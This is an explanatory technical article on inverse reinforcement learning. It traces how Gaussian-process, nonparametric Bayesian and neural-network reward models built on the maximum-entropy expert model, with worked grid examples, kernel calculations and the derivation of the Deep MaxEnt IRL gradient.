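# How neural networks displaced Gaussian processes and nonparametric priors as reward models in inverse reinforcement learning

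## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and why does the form of the reward matter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods are machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. A reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, -1 for a loss) but hard to write for cleaning a table, even though almost anyone can demonstrate the task. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is a model of Google Maps users' route preferences,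 fitted to 110 million trips.

### The grid and the missing reward

Most IRL methods describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). Picture a walker on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where campfires (A) and buckets of water (B) stand here and there. The MDP for this walker has five parts:

- the states, here the 100 cells;
- the actions, here a step in one of four directions or staying put;
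- the transition probabilities, which say where each action leads (the ground is slippery, so a step sometimes goes astray);
- the reward $r(s)$ for being in cell $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of its face value.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each cell. Its value is the discounted reward the walker can expect to collect by following it, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. A demonstration is a list of the cells visited along a path and the action taken in each. A state feature is any number computable from a cell, such as the distance to the nearest campfire.

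An IRL algorithm receives all of this except the reward, plus some demonstrations, and looks for a reward that explains them. Many rewards do, including one that is zero everywhere, so every method needs a way to choose among them.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats Russell's argument that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does, which is a reason to infer the reward instead of copying the policy. For example, the rule "in the cell at row 3, column 7, go left" is no longer useful if the campfires move, but the goal "stay near a fire that has water beside it" still applies.

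### The MaxEnt model of an imperfect expert

To get from a path to a reward, one needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The obvious model has the expert always taking the best action. Real demonstrations break it at once. After a single careless step, no strictly optimal expert could have produced the path, unless the reward is a degenerate one that makes every path equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were working with over 100,000 miles of noisy GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and they dropped the assumption. In their model, MaxEnt IRL, the probability of a path $\zeta$ grows exponentially with its total reward when actions have certain outcomes:

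$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \zeta} r(s)\Big)$$

Two paths with the same total reward are equally likely. A path worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth three units more is about 20 times as likely. The name comes from the principle behind the formula, which is to choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the expert's average features. This choice adds no assumptions beyond those averages.

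Nobody can list every path on a grid of any size, so in practice the calculation goes through two quantities. $Q(s,a)$ is the worth of taking action $a$ in cell $s$ and carrying on from there, and $V(s)$ is the worth of being in $s$ at all. The "soft" Bellman equations tie them together:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next cell. One starts from a guess at $V$ and applies the two equations in turn until the numbers stop changing. The ordinary Bellman equation would set $V$ to the largest $Q$. The log-sum-exp is a blurred maximum: it sits close to the largest $Q$ when one action stands out, and somewhat above it when several are about as good. The probability of an action is then

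$$P(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

Suppose the walker has only two moves, with $Q$ values of 2 and 0. Then $V = \log(e^2 + 1) \approx 2.13$, and the walker takes the better move with probability 0.88. If the gap between the $Q$ values shrinks to 0.1, that probability falls to 0.52, and if the gap grows to 5, it rises above 0.99. The modelled expert therefore makes more mistakes when less is at stake.

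The log-likelihood of a set of demonstrations $D$ adds up the log-probabilities of the actions in them, over every path $i$ and time step $t$:

$$\log P(D \mid r) = \sum_i \sum_t \big(Q(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) - V(s_{i,t})\big)$$

Fitting a reward means changing $r$ to increase this sum. Each change to $r$ also changes $Q$ and $V$, so every step of the fit requires solving a planning problem.

The model tolerates imperfect experts. In the two-move case, the better action contributes -0.13 to the sum and the worse one -2.13. A mistake lowers the sum by a finite amount, and a run of sensible actions outweighs it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this as treating suboptimal actions as random mistakes. But the model assumes that mistakes are haphazard and become rarer as they lose more reward. If an expert makes the same serious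 mistake every time, the fitted reward will tend to represent it as a preference.

Economists explain the same formula differently. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent chooses optimally but responds to random influences that the observer cannot see, and the resulting choice probabilities have the same softmax form. Variation in the agent's choices therefore need not be error.

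The path formula holds only when actions have deterministic outcomes, which they don't on slippery ground. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an agent that can reach a goal by a safe two-step route or try a shortcut that half the time ends in a reward of -100. Multiplying the path formula by the transition probabilities penalizes the successful shortcut by only $\log 2$, about 0.7, so the model can then predict that a sensible agent gambles. The soft Bellman equations avoid this because $Q$ averages over everything that might happen next. Strictly, that version is maximum causal entropy IRL, though the main papers on nonlinear rewards just call it MaxEnt.

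*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) traces many current methods to this model, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it because it handles imperfect experts and random outcomes.

### From a number per cell to a function of features

Nothing so far restricts $r$. On the small grid, one could treat it as 100 free numbers and adjust them directly to raise the likelihood. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun pointed out in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* that such a reward is unlikely to have meaningful structure and is not portable to new state spaces. A value of 0.8 for row 3, column 7 applies only to that position, so it is no use once the grid is redrawn. Even on the original grid, what the walker did beside one campfire has no bearing on the number stored for a similar cell beside another.

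The remedy is to compute the reward from features. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) write the reward as $r = g(f, \theta)$, where $f$ is a state's feature vector, $g$ is the chosen type of function and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. States with similar features then get similar rewards, and the same $g$ can be applied to the features of a new grid.

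Early methods mostly took $g$ to be a weighted sum of features, $r = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \dots$. Ziebart and colleagues described the more than 300,000 road segments in the Pittsburgh network with 22 features, such as road type, speed and number of lanes, so they could fit 22 weights instead of a separate reward for each segment. A policy's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature counts, so a learner that matches the expert's feature counts gets the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this property to train a learner that performs close to the expert's level even if it never recovers the expert's reward. With a linear reward and deterministic dynamics, the MaxEnt fitting problem is also convex, so it has no poor local optima.

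All of this depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the features somebody supplied.

### Where a weighted sum breaks

A linear reward cannot represent the campfire and bucket example. A fire with water at hand is pleasant, a fire with no water is dangerous, and a bucket by itself is neither. Suppose one feature records whether a fire is nearby and the other records whether a bucket is nearby. A lone fire is bad, so the weight on fire must be negative. A lone bucket is worth nothing, so the weight on bucket must be zero. The reward for having both is then negative, when it should be positive. No choice of weights fixes this, and neither does adding a constant.

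The best compromise is worse than one might guess. Weight the four cases equally, allow a constant, and fit by least squares:

| Fire nearby | Bucket nearby | True reward | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | -0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | +0.5 |
| yes | no | -1 | -0.5 |
| yes | yes | +1 | +0.5 |

The weight on fire has dropped to zero. A walker who follows this reward heads for the nearest bucket whether or not there is a fire, and treats unattended fires like empty ground.

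A third feature, "fire and bucket both nearby", would solve the problem if it had a weight of 2 and fire had a weight of -1, but someone has to know to add it. The true reward in Objectworld, the grid benchmark of Levine and colleagues, has the same form. A 32 by 32 version with two object colours has 128 yes-or-no features, which make 8,128 possible pairs and many more triples.

There are three main ways to overcome the limits of the weighted sum. The first is to have the algorithm build the conjunctions itself, as in BNP-FIRL, Choi and Kim's nonparametric method from 2013. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that this limits the reward to piecewise constant functions. The second is to model $g$ as a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, as in GPIRL, the 2011 method of Levine and colleagues. The third is to make $g$ a neural network, as in Deep MaxEnt IRL, from 2015.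 Networks had served as IRL cost functions before. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) dates the first to 2010, in work based on margins between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives rather than on MaxEnt.

GPIRL and Deep MaxEnt IRL both start from the MaxEnt model of the expert, so they offer a fairly clean comparison between two choices of $g$. Because both allow the reward to be nonlinear in the features, the argument from matching feature counts no longer applies to either. Gleave and Toyer observe that the method can still be interpreted as maximum likelihood and appears to work well in practice.

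### One best reward or a distribution over rewards

Whatever $g$ is, the demonstrations seldom settle it. Bayes' rule combines what one believed about rewards beforehand, the prior $P(r)$, with the likelihood:

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)\,P(r)$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, a distribution over rewards. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate keeps only its peak, the most probable reward or parameter setting.

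If no lone bucket stood within the walker's reach, the demonstrations give no information about the reward for lone buckets. The posterior for that reward is then as wide as the prior, and the MAP estimate is the prior's mode, perhaps 0. If the walker instead passed fifty lone buckets with complete indifference, the MAP estimate is again about 0, but the posterior is narrow. The estimates alone don't distinguish the two cases, and the difference matters a good deal if the next grid is full of buckets.

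Researchers settle for the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, because inferring the full posterior takes a lot of computation. The original Bayesian IRL method, by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), draws many sample rewards from the posterior, and evaluating each one requires planning. As late as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that such methods had worked only in relatively simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs. Wulfmeier and colleagues frame the training of their network as MAP estimation, with a penalty on large weights serving as the prior. GPIRL also searches for the most probable reward values and kernel settings, so using a GP does not by itself produce a full posterior over rewards.

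### Scoring a learned reward

Arora and Doshi conclude that a learned reward should be judged by how much value an agent loses when it follows the resulting policy instead of the optimal one. Comparing the learned reward with the true one cell by cell is a poor test, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the numbers look badly wrong but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Counting the cells where the two policies disagree is not much better, since one wrong step next to a fire can matter more than twenty in open ground.

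The expected value difference (EVD) measures how much true reward is lost by acting on the learned reward. Levine and colleagues compute the optimal deterministic policy for the learned reward, evaluate it under the true reward, and subtract the result from the value of the truly optimal policy. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. For example, the walker with the faulty weighted sum has settled beside a lone bucket and receives 0 per step. A spot by a fire with water gives 1 per step, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ adds up to 10 over an endless stay. If such a spot was close by, the EVD is nearly 10. Because the EVD requires a known true reward, it suits synthetic benchmarks far better than recordings of real people. It is also in units of reward, so scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

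A learned reward can have a low EVD on the training grid because of how the objects happen to be placed. If every bucket there stood beside a fire, "go to the nearest bucket" would do very well even if the true reward depended on fires. The transfer test checks for this by keeping the learned reward, placing the objects at random again, and computing the EVD on the new grid without further demonstrations. A reward that depends on the wrong features tends to have a higher EVD there. Levine and colleagues used four additional random environments for each one they trained on, and repeated every test eight times.

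The test changes the map but not the dynamics, which makes it easier than the transfer that Russell's argument implies. Arora and Doshi write that a reward remains just as transferable when the noise in the transitions changes, which is true of the expert's actual reward but not, in general, of one inferred from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, demonstrations under one set of dynamics cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under another. Rewards can transfer when the expert gives demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which dynamics the expert demonstrates under next.

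## How did Gaussian processes and other nonparametric priors model a reward?

A GP model of the reward specifies how similar two states' rewards should be, given their features, and leaves the shape of the function open. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) defines a GP as a set of random quantities, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In IRL, these quantities are the rewards that the unknown function gives to every possible feature vector. Before any demonstrations, each has mean zero, and a kernel function gives the covariance between any two. Statisticians call such models nonparametric because they have no fixed list of weights, and the number of values to fit grows with the number of points at which one estimates the function.

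### Computing a kernel by hand

In GPIRL, Levine and colleagues mainly use this kernel:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2\Big)$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ in state $i$, $\beta$ is the overall variance of the reward, and $\lambda_k$ is a relevance weight, one for each feature. Describe each cell of the walker's grid by its distance to the nearest campfire and to the nearest bucket, and take three cells:

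| Cell | Distance to fire | Distance to bucket |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 3 |

With $\beta$ and both weights set to 1, covariances are also correlations. Cells $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by 1 in one feature, so their covariance is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. Cells $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ by 2 in the other feature, which gives $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ in both, which gives $e^{-2.5} \approx 0.08$. Learning that the reward at $x_1$ is 1 raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.61 at $x_2$ but only to 0.14 at $x_3$.

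The relevance weights set how much a difference in each feature lowers the correlation between two states' rewards. With a weight of zero on the bucket distance, $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 1 and must have the same reward. The model would then be wrong if a bucket is close enough to help at $x_1$ but too far away at $x_3$. Zero is the right weight for the distance to the nearest tree, which doesn't affect the walker's comfort.

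### From a few stored rewards to a whole grid

GPIRL stores reward values $u$ at a limited set of feature vectors $X_u$, the inducing points, and computes every other reward from them:

$$r = K_{ru} K_{uu}^{-1} u$$

$K_{uu}$ contains the kernel values between the inducing points, and $K_{ru}$ contains those between all states and the inducing points. Suppose the inducing points are $x_1$ and $x_3$, with stored rewards of +1 and -1. Multiplying these rewards by $K_{uu}^{-1}$ corrects for the correlation between the two points and gives coefficients of about +1.16 and -1.16. The reward at $x_2$ is then $0.61 \times 1.16 - 0.08 \times 1.16 \approx 0.61$. A cell eight steps from both the nearest fire and the nearest bucket has almost no correlation with either point, so its reward is 0.

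For a new grid, one computes the new cells' features, builds a new $K_{ru}$, and keeps $u$ and the kernel as they were.

The simplest choice of $X_u$ is the feature vectors of all states, but the algorithm has to invert $K_{uu}$ at every iteration, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of points. Levine and colleagues instead used the states on the demonstrated paths and added random states up to a chosen total. Sixteen demonstrations of eight steps visit at most 128 of the 1,024 cells on a 32 by 32 grid. Two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions, but nobody knows beforehand where those regions are. Osa and colleagues point out that the choice of points affects both the amount of computation and whether the solution covers the true reward.

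Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, reused this reward model for tasks with continuous states and actions, and placed all the inducing points on the demonstrated paths. On a simulated two-link robot arm, they gave the algorithms only the position of the arm's tip as features, and only the GP version learned the reward. When a weighted sum of the supplied features could represent the reward, the GP version, being more flexible, needed more demonstrations than their linear version.

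### The objective, and the variance set to zero

In ordinary GP regression, somebody measures noisy outputs and the GP interpolates between them. In IRL both the stored rewards $u$ and the kernel settings $\theta$ (that is, $\beta$ and the relevance weights) are unknown, and the only evidence about them is the expert's actions. Levine and colleagues look for the pair that is most probable given the demonstrations $D$:

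$$P(u, \theta \mid D, X_u) \propto \left[\int P(D \mid r)\, P(r \mid u, \theta, X_u)\, dr\right] P(u, \theta \mid X_u)$$

The first factor in the integral is the MaxEnt likelihood. The second is the distribution of the rewards given $u$, which is needed because $u$ does not fully determine the other rewards. In the example, the exact GP gives the reward at $x_2$ a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80. In general, the rewards have mean $K_{ru} K_{uu}^{-1} u$ and covariance $K_{rr} - K_{ru} K_{uu}^{-1} K_{ur}$, where $K_{rr}$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of states.

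The integral averages the likelihood over all rewards compatible with $u$. It has no closed form because $P(D \mid r)$ depends on $r$ through the soft Bellman equations. Levine and colleagues remove the integral by setting the covariance to zero, so that $r$ equals its mean. They justify this by arguing that anyone applying the fitted GP to a new environment will want the single most likely reward there, which has the same form as the mean.

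GPIRL takes its approximation from work on sparse Gaussian processes, where Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen call it the deterministic training conditional. Their version removes the variance only at the training points. Predictions at new inputs still have variance, which grows back to the prior variance far from the inducing points. GPIRL uses only the mean in new environments too, so it produces a single reward function without error bars.

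With the integral gone, the logarithm of the objective is

$$\underbrace{\log P(D \mid r = K_{ru} K_{uu}^{-1} u)}_{\text{MaxEnt likelihood}} \;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac{1}{2} u^{\top} K_{uu}^{-1} u - \tfrac{1}{2} \log |K_{uu}| - \tfrac{n}{2} \log 2\pi}_{\text{GP log marginal likelihood}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log P(\theta)}_{\text{prior on kernel settings}}$$

where $n$ is the number of inducing points. One iteration of the fit goes as follows:

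1. Build $K_{uu}$ from the current kernel settings and invert it.
2. Compute the reward of every state from $u$.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for that reward and add up the log-probabilities of the demonstrated actions.
4. Add the GP term and the prior.
5. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to $u$ and $\theta$, and pass it to L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, to choose the next values.

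Because L-BFGS optimizes the kernel settings together with $u$, the objective is generally not convex, and the optimizer can stop at a poor local optimum. Levine and colleagues therefore restart it a few times from random settings, using a scheme they describe in the paper's supplement.

### How irrelevant features drop out

*GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) splits the marginal likelihood into a data fit and a complexity penalty. The data fit term, which contains $u^{\top} K_{uu}^{-1} u$, lowers the likelihood more when points that the kernel treats as similar have very different rewards. The complexity penalty, which contains $\log |K_{uu}|$, is larger for kernels with low correlations, because they allow many different patterns of reward and so assign little probability to each. Kernels with high correlations concentrate probability on a few smooth patterns.

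Cells $x_1$ and $x_3$, which differ only in the distance to a bucket, show the two terms at work. The table gives their sum at $\beta = 1$, without the constant:

| Rewards at $x_1$ and $x_3$ | Bucket weight 1 (correlation 0.14) | Bucket weight 0.1 (correlation 0.82) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | -0.87 | 0.00 |
| +1 and -1 | -1.15 | -4.96 |

The kernel that nearly ignores buckets scores better if the two cells have the same reward, but it loses 3.8 units if they have opposite rewards, which makes the pair about 45 times less probable. A feature therefore keeps a high weight only when explaining the demonstrations requires rewards that vary with that feature. Rasmussen describes this as an automatic Occam's razor. A linear reward has no such term unless someone adds a penalty on its weights.

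Occam's razor can fail in GPIRL because the method fits the reward values as well as the kernel. Levine and colleagues explain that if all the rewards at the inducing points shrink to zero, the fit term is zero for any kernel. The relevance weights can then shrink too, until the inducing points become perfectly correlated and $-\tfrac{1}{2} \log |K_{uu}|$ goes to infinity. The best-scoring reward would be zero everywhere. In ordinary regression, the measured outputs and their noise prevent this.

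Their remedy has two parts. First, they treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, which adds 0.01 to the expected squared difference in each feature between any two points. With both relevance weights at 1, even two inducing points with identical features have a correlation of at most 0.99. But this cap rises towards 1 as the weights shrink, so they also add a term $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2})$ to the prior, which penalises points that nearly determine each other. For two points with a correlation of 0.99 and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is about 5,000, compared with a gain of 2 from the determinant. The penalty is inversely proportional to $\beta^2$, so the fit can still switch a feature off by raising $\beta$, the overall variance.

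The prior also contains $-\sum_k \log(\lambda_k + 1)$, which favours sparse weights. Lowering a weight from 1 to 0 raises this term by 0.69, while lowering one from 101 to 100 raises it by about 0.01, so small weights tend to vanish and large ones stay. Levine and colleagues chose this penalty because it worked best of those they tried, so GPIRL's ability to ignore distractors depends partly on a hand-picked prior.

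### A kernel for sharp steps

The kernel described so far favours rewards that change smoothly. The Objectworld reward jumps at fixed distances and is flat in between, and a kernel with a single weight per feature fits that shape badly. Suppose the reward jumps at a distance of 3. Making the rewards at distances 2 and 4 almost independent, with a correlation of 0.008, requires a weight of about 2.4. With that weight, the rewards at distances 1 and 2 have a correlation of only 0.30, although both distances lie on the same flat stretch.

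Levine and colleagues get round this by passing each feature through a sigmoid before the kernel compares it:

$$w_k(x_{ik}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(x_{ik} - m_k)/\ell_k\big)}$$

Fitting the model determines the centre $m_k$ and the width $\ell_k$ along with everything else. With a centre of 3 and a width of 0.2, distances 1 and 2 both map to nearly 0, and distances 4 and 5 to nearly 1. A weight of 10 on the warped feature gives the same correlation of 0.008 across the step, and more than 0.999 between distances 1 and 2. Warping the feature is more flexible than fitting a sigmoid to the reward itself, because the reward can still vary in complicated ways close to the centre.

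The warp makes the optimisation harder. As its width shrinks, the gradient with respect to its centre falls to zero, so a step that forms in the wrong place stays there. The random restarts matter most for this kernel, which Levine and colleagues used in their tests with continuous features.

### Rewards built from logical conjunctions

A short list of rules can also represent a reward with flat regions and sharp edges. Levine, Popović and Koltun tried this a year before GPIRL, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Their method, FIRL, joins yes-or-no features into logical conjunctions and assumes that the expert acts optimally. Choi and Kim's BNP-FIRL, introduced in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), puts a prior over the conjunctions and allows for mistakes by the expert.

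A person supplies atomic features, such as "the nearest bucket is less than 2 cells away". A composite feature is a conjunction of atomic features or their negations, and the reward is a weighted sum of composite features. The missing feature from the campfire example, "fire and bucket both nearby", is a composite feature.

With $M$ atomic features there are up to $3^M$ conjunctions, because each atomic feature can appear plain, appear negated or be absent. Four colours on a 32 by 32 grid give 128 atomic features and about $10^{61}$ conjunctions. BNP-FIRL handles this with the Indian buffet process, a prior over yes-or-no tables with an unlimited number of columns. In the usual metaphor, atomic features are customers and composites are dishes. Customer $m$ takes each existing dish with probability equal to the number of earlier customers who took it divided by $m$, then adds a random number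 of new dishes, $\alpha/m$ on average. Popular composites therefore collect more conditions, and new ones become rarer. At $\alpha = 1$, the process produces about five composites on average from 128 atomic features, but any number is possible. Under further priors, each condition has a one-half probability of being negated, and composites that leave out most atomic features are favoured.

Choi and Kim sample from the posterior with a Markov chain, a long random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their probability. At each step, the sampler proposes to add, drop or negate a condition, create a composite, or change a weight, then accepts or rejects the proposal largely according to how well the resulting reward explains the demonstrations. The likelihood is a softmax over $Q$ values, as in GPIRL, but BNP-FIRL uses the $Q$ values of an optimal agent, while GPIRL uses the soft values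 of MaxEnt. The final estimate is the average of the sampled rewards, so BNP-FIRL, unlike GPIRL, works with a distribution over rewards.

On an Objectworld grid, the most probable sample had four composites:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 within 3 cells, colour 2 within 2 |
| -11.53 | colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2 |
| -7.29 | colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2, colour 3 within 9 |
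| 0.51 | colour 3 not within 9 |

The true reward was +1 in the first case, -2 in the second and 0 elsewhere. The learned rewards have the right signs and the table makes the rule clear, but it also includes colour 3, a distractor that moves the reward of the bad cells between about -11 and -19. FIRL produced 21 features for the same domain. GPIRL's relevance weights would show which colours matter, but the rule that combines them is only implicit in the stored values.

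Each composite is either true or false in a given state, so four of them allow at most 16 different rewards. The learned function is therefore piecewise constant. It can only approximate a reward that declines gradually with distance as a series of steps, which occur only at thresholds someone supplied.

Choi and Kim also applied the method to 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, where the learned reward penalized hard left turns most heavily. BNP-FIRL predicted 86.3% of turns correctly, compared with 80.3% for linear MaxEnt IRL. An earlier Bayesian method of theirs, which used the same atomic features without conjunctions, reached 85.0%, so most of the improvement over MaxEnt did not come from the nonlinear features. They left GPIRL out of the comparison because it was not straightforward to adapt to trips that have different destinations but share one reward.

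In this literature, "nonparametric" can also refer to the number of rewards rather than the shape of each one. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, do not fix in advance how many different rewards produced the demonstrations.

### Learning from preferences between actions

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, developed another GP method at about the same time, and confusingly abbreviated it GPIRL too. They give each action its own GP over states and turn the demonstrations into preferences. For every observed state they draw a graph with two layers: the actions the expert took there on top, the remaining actions below. An arrow from an upper action $a$ to a lower action $b$ means that the expert prefers $a$, and it has probability

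$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the noise level. For the walker with two moves worth 2 and 0, and $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.92, close to the 0.88 of the MaxEnt model. If the expert took several actions in the same state, an extra term favours equal $Q$ values for them.

Qiao and Beling compute $Q$ by assuming that the agent will continue with the expert's observed actions. This makes $Q$ linear in the rewards, so for fixed kernel settings the search for the most probable reward is convex and cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Levine and colleagues' method, by contrast, must replan after every change to the reward. Qiao and Beling also keep a predictive variance for the reward at unseen states, but their kernel has one scale for all state features, so it cannot exclude an irrelevant one.

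Their experiments were small. On grids, their method reached the expert's goal more often than Ng and Russell's linear method from 2000, especially with few observations. In a simulation of an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley, they observed the expert in half the states, and the policy from the inferred reward did about as well as the one from the true reward. They did not compare their method with Levine and colleagues' method, and neither test had distractor features.

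## How does maximum-entropy deep IRL train a neural network as the reward?

In Deep MaxEnt IRL, the reward is a neural network, a chain of layers that turns a state's features into one number. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function such as the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The layers between the features and the output are called hidden layers.

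Two hidden units are enough for the campfire reward that no weighted sum could represent. Let $F$ be 1 if a fire is nearby and $B$ be 1 if a bucket is nearby, and otherwise 0:

$$r = -\mathrm{ReLU}(F) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F + B - 1)$$

The second unit outputs 1 only when both are nearby, so a fire alone gets -1, a bucket alone gets 0, and the two together get +1. The network can learn this conjunction without anyone specifying it by hand. It starts with arbitrary weights, and each training step shifts all of them slightly in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable.

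### One training step

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, and Wulfmeier (2018), in *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation*, spells out the algorithm in more detail. It starts from random weights $\theta$ and repeats six steps:

1. Feed the features of every state through the network to get a reward for every state.
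2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for these rewards, which gives $Q$, $V$ and the modelled expert's policy.
3. Propagate this policy forward from the start of the demonstrations to get the expected state visitation counts $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$, the number of visits the modelled expert would make to each state.
4. Subtract these from the demonstrated counts $\mu_D$. The result is the error signal, one number per state.
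5. Backpropagate the error signal through the network to get the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to every weight.
6. Add the gradient of the prior on the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction of the total.

The error signal is positive in cells that the expert visited more often than the model predicts, and the update tends to raise the reward there. The signal is zero in cells that neither the expert nor the modelled expert visits, but these cells still get rewards because the same weights compute the rewards of all cells.

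Step 2 starts with $V = 0$ at the goal and minus infinity everywhere else, and finite values spread outwards from the goal with each sweep. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat mainly the undiscounted case, $\gamma = 1$, in which the sweeps may not converge. Ziebart and colleagues warned that the sum over all paths to a goal can be infinite even if every reward is negative. Suppose the walker has five actions and every step has a reward of $-1$. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths by about 5 and the weight of each path by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the longer paths together weigh more than the shorter ones, and $V$ keeps rising by about 0.6 per sweep in the middle of a large grid. The sum converges only if the reward per step is below $-\ln 5 \approx -1.61$. A freshly initialised network with outputs near zero gives rewards too high for convergence. The problem can be avoided by using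 a discount factor below 1 or by stopping at a fixed path length, as Ziebart and colleagues did.

Step 3 can be pictured with ten walkers who begin in the start cell. At each time step, the policy divides the walkers in a cell among the actions, in fractions if necessary, and the transition probabilities divide those who chose an action among the next cells. Adding up the walkers in each cell over all time steps gives $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ without listing any paths. Any inaccuracy in $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ carries over into the error signal, and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an exact MaxEnt algorithm that learned better rewards than approximate ones did.

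The last step usually includes weight decay. A Gaussian prior centred on zero adds $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the objective being maximised. The gradient of this term is $-\lambda\theta$, so each update pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Wulfmeier and colleagues write the gradient as $\lambda\theta$, which is the sign for a loss to be minimised. They also mention penalising the absolute values of the weights, adding noise to the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

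Steps 2 and 3 need the transition probabilities, and the algorithm repeats both steps after every change to the weights. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) finds the same two-level loop in many classic and modern IRL methods. The outer loop updates the reward by comparing the expert with the learner, and the inner loop updates the learner's policy.

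### Why the error signal is a difference in visits

In ordinary regression, a network trains on examples of the right output, and the error is the target minus the prediction. IRL has no target rewards, but because of the form of the MaxEnt likelihood, the difference in visits takes the place of that error.

Take deterministic transitions and no discounting. If a path $\zeta$ visits state $s$ a total of $\mu_\zeta(s)$ times, its total reward is $R(\zeta) = \sum_s \mu_\zeta(s)\, r(s)$, and its log-probability is

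$$\log P(\zeta) = R(\zeta) - \log \sum_{\zeta'} \exp R(\zeta')$$

Now raise the reward of one state $s$ slightly. The first term grows at the rate $\mu_\zeta(s)$. Differentiating the second term gives the visits to $s$ on each possible path, weighted by $\exp R(\zeta') / \sum_{\zeta''} \exp R(\zeta'')$, which is that path's probability. The weighted sum is therefore the expected number of visits:

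$$\frac{\partial \log P(\zeta)}{\partial r(s)} = \mu_\zeta(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$$

Adding this up over the demonstrations and applying the chain rule gives the gradient for the weights:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(D \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \underbrace{\big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)}_{\text{from planning}} \; \underbrace{\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{from backpropagation}}$$

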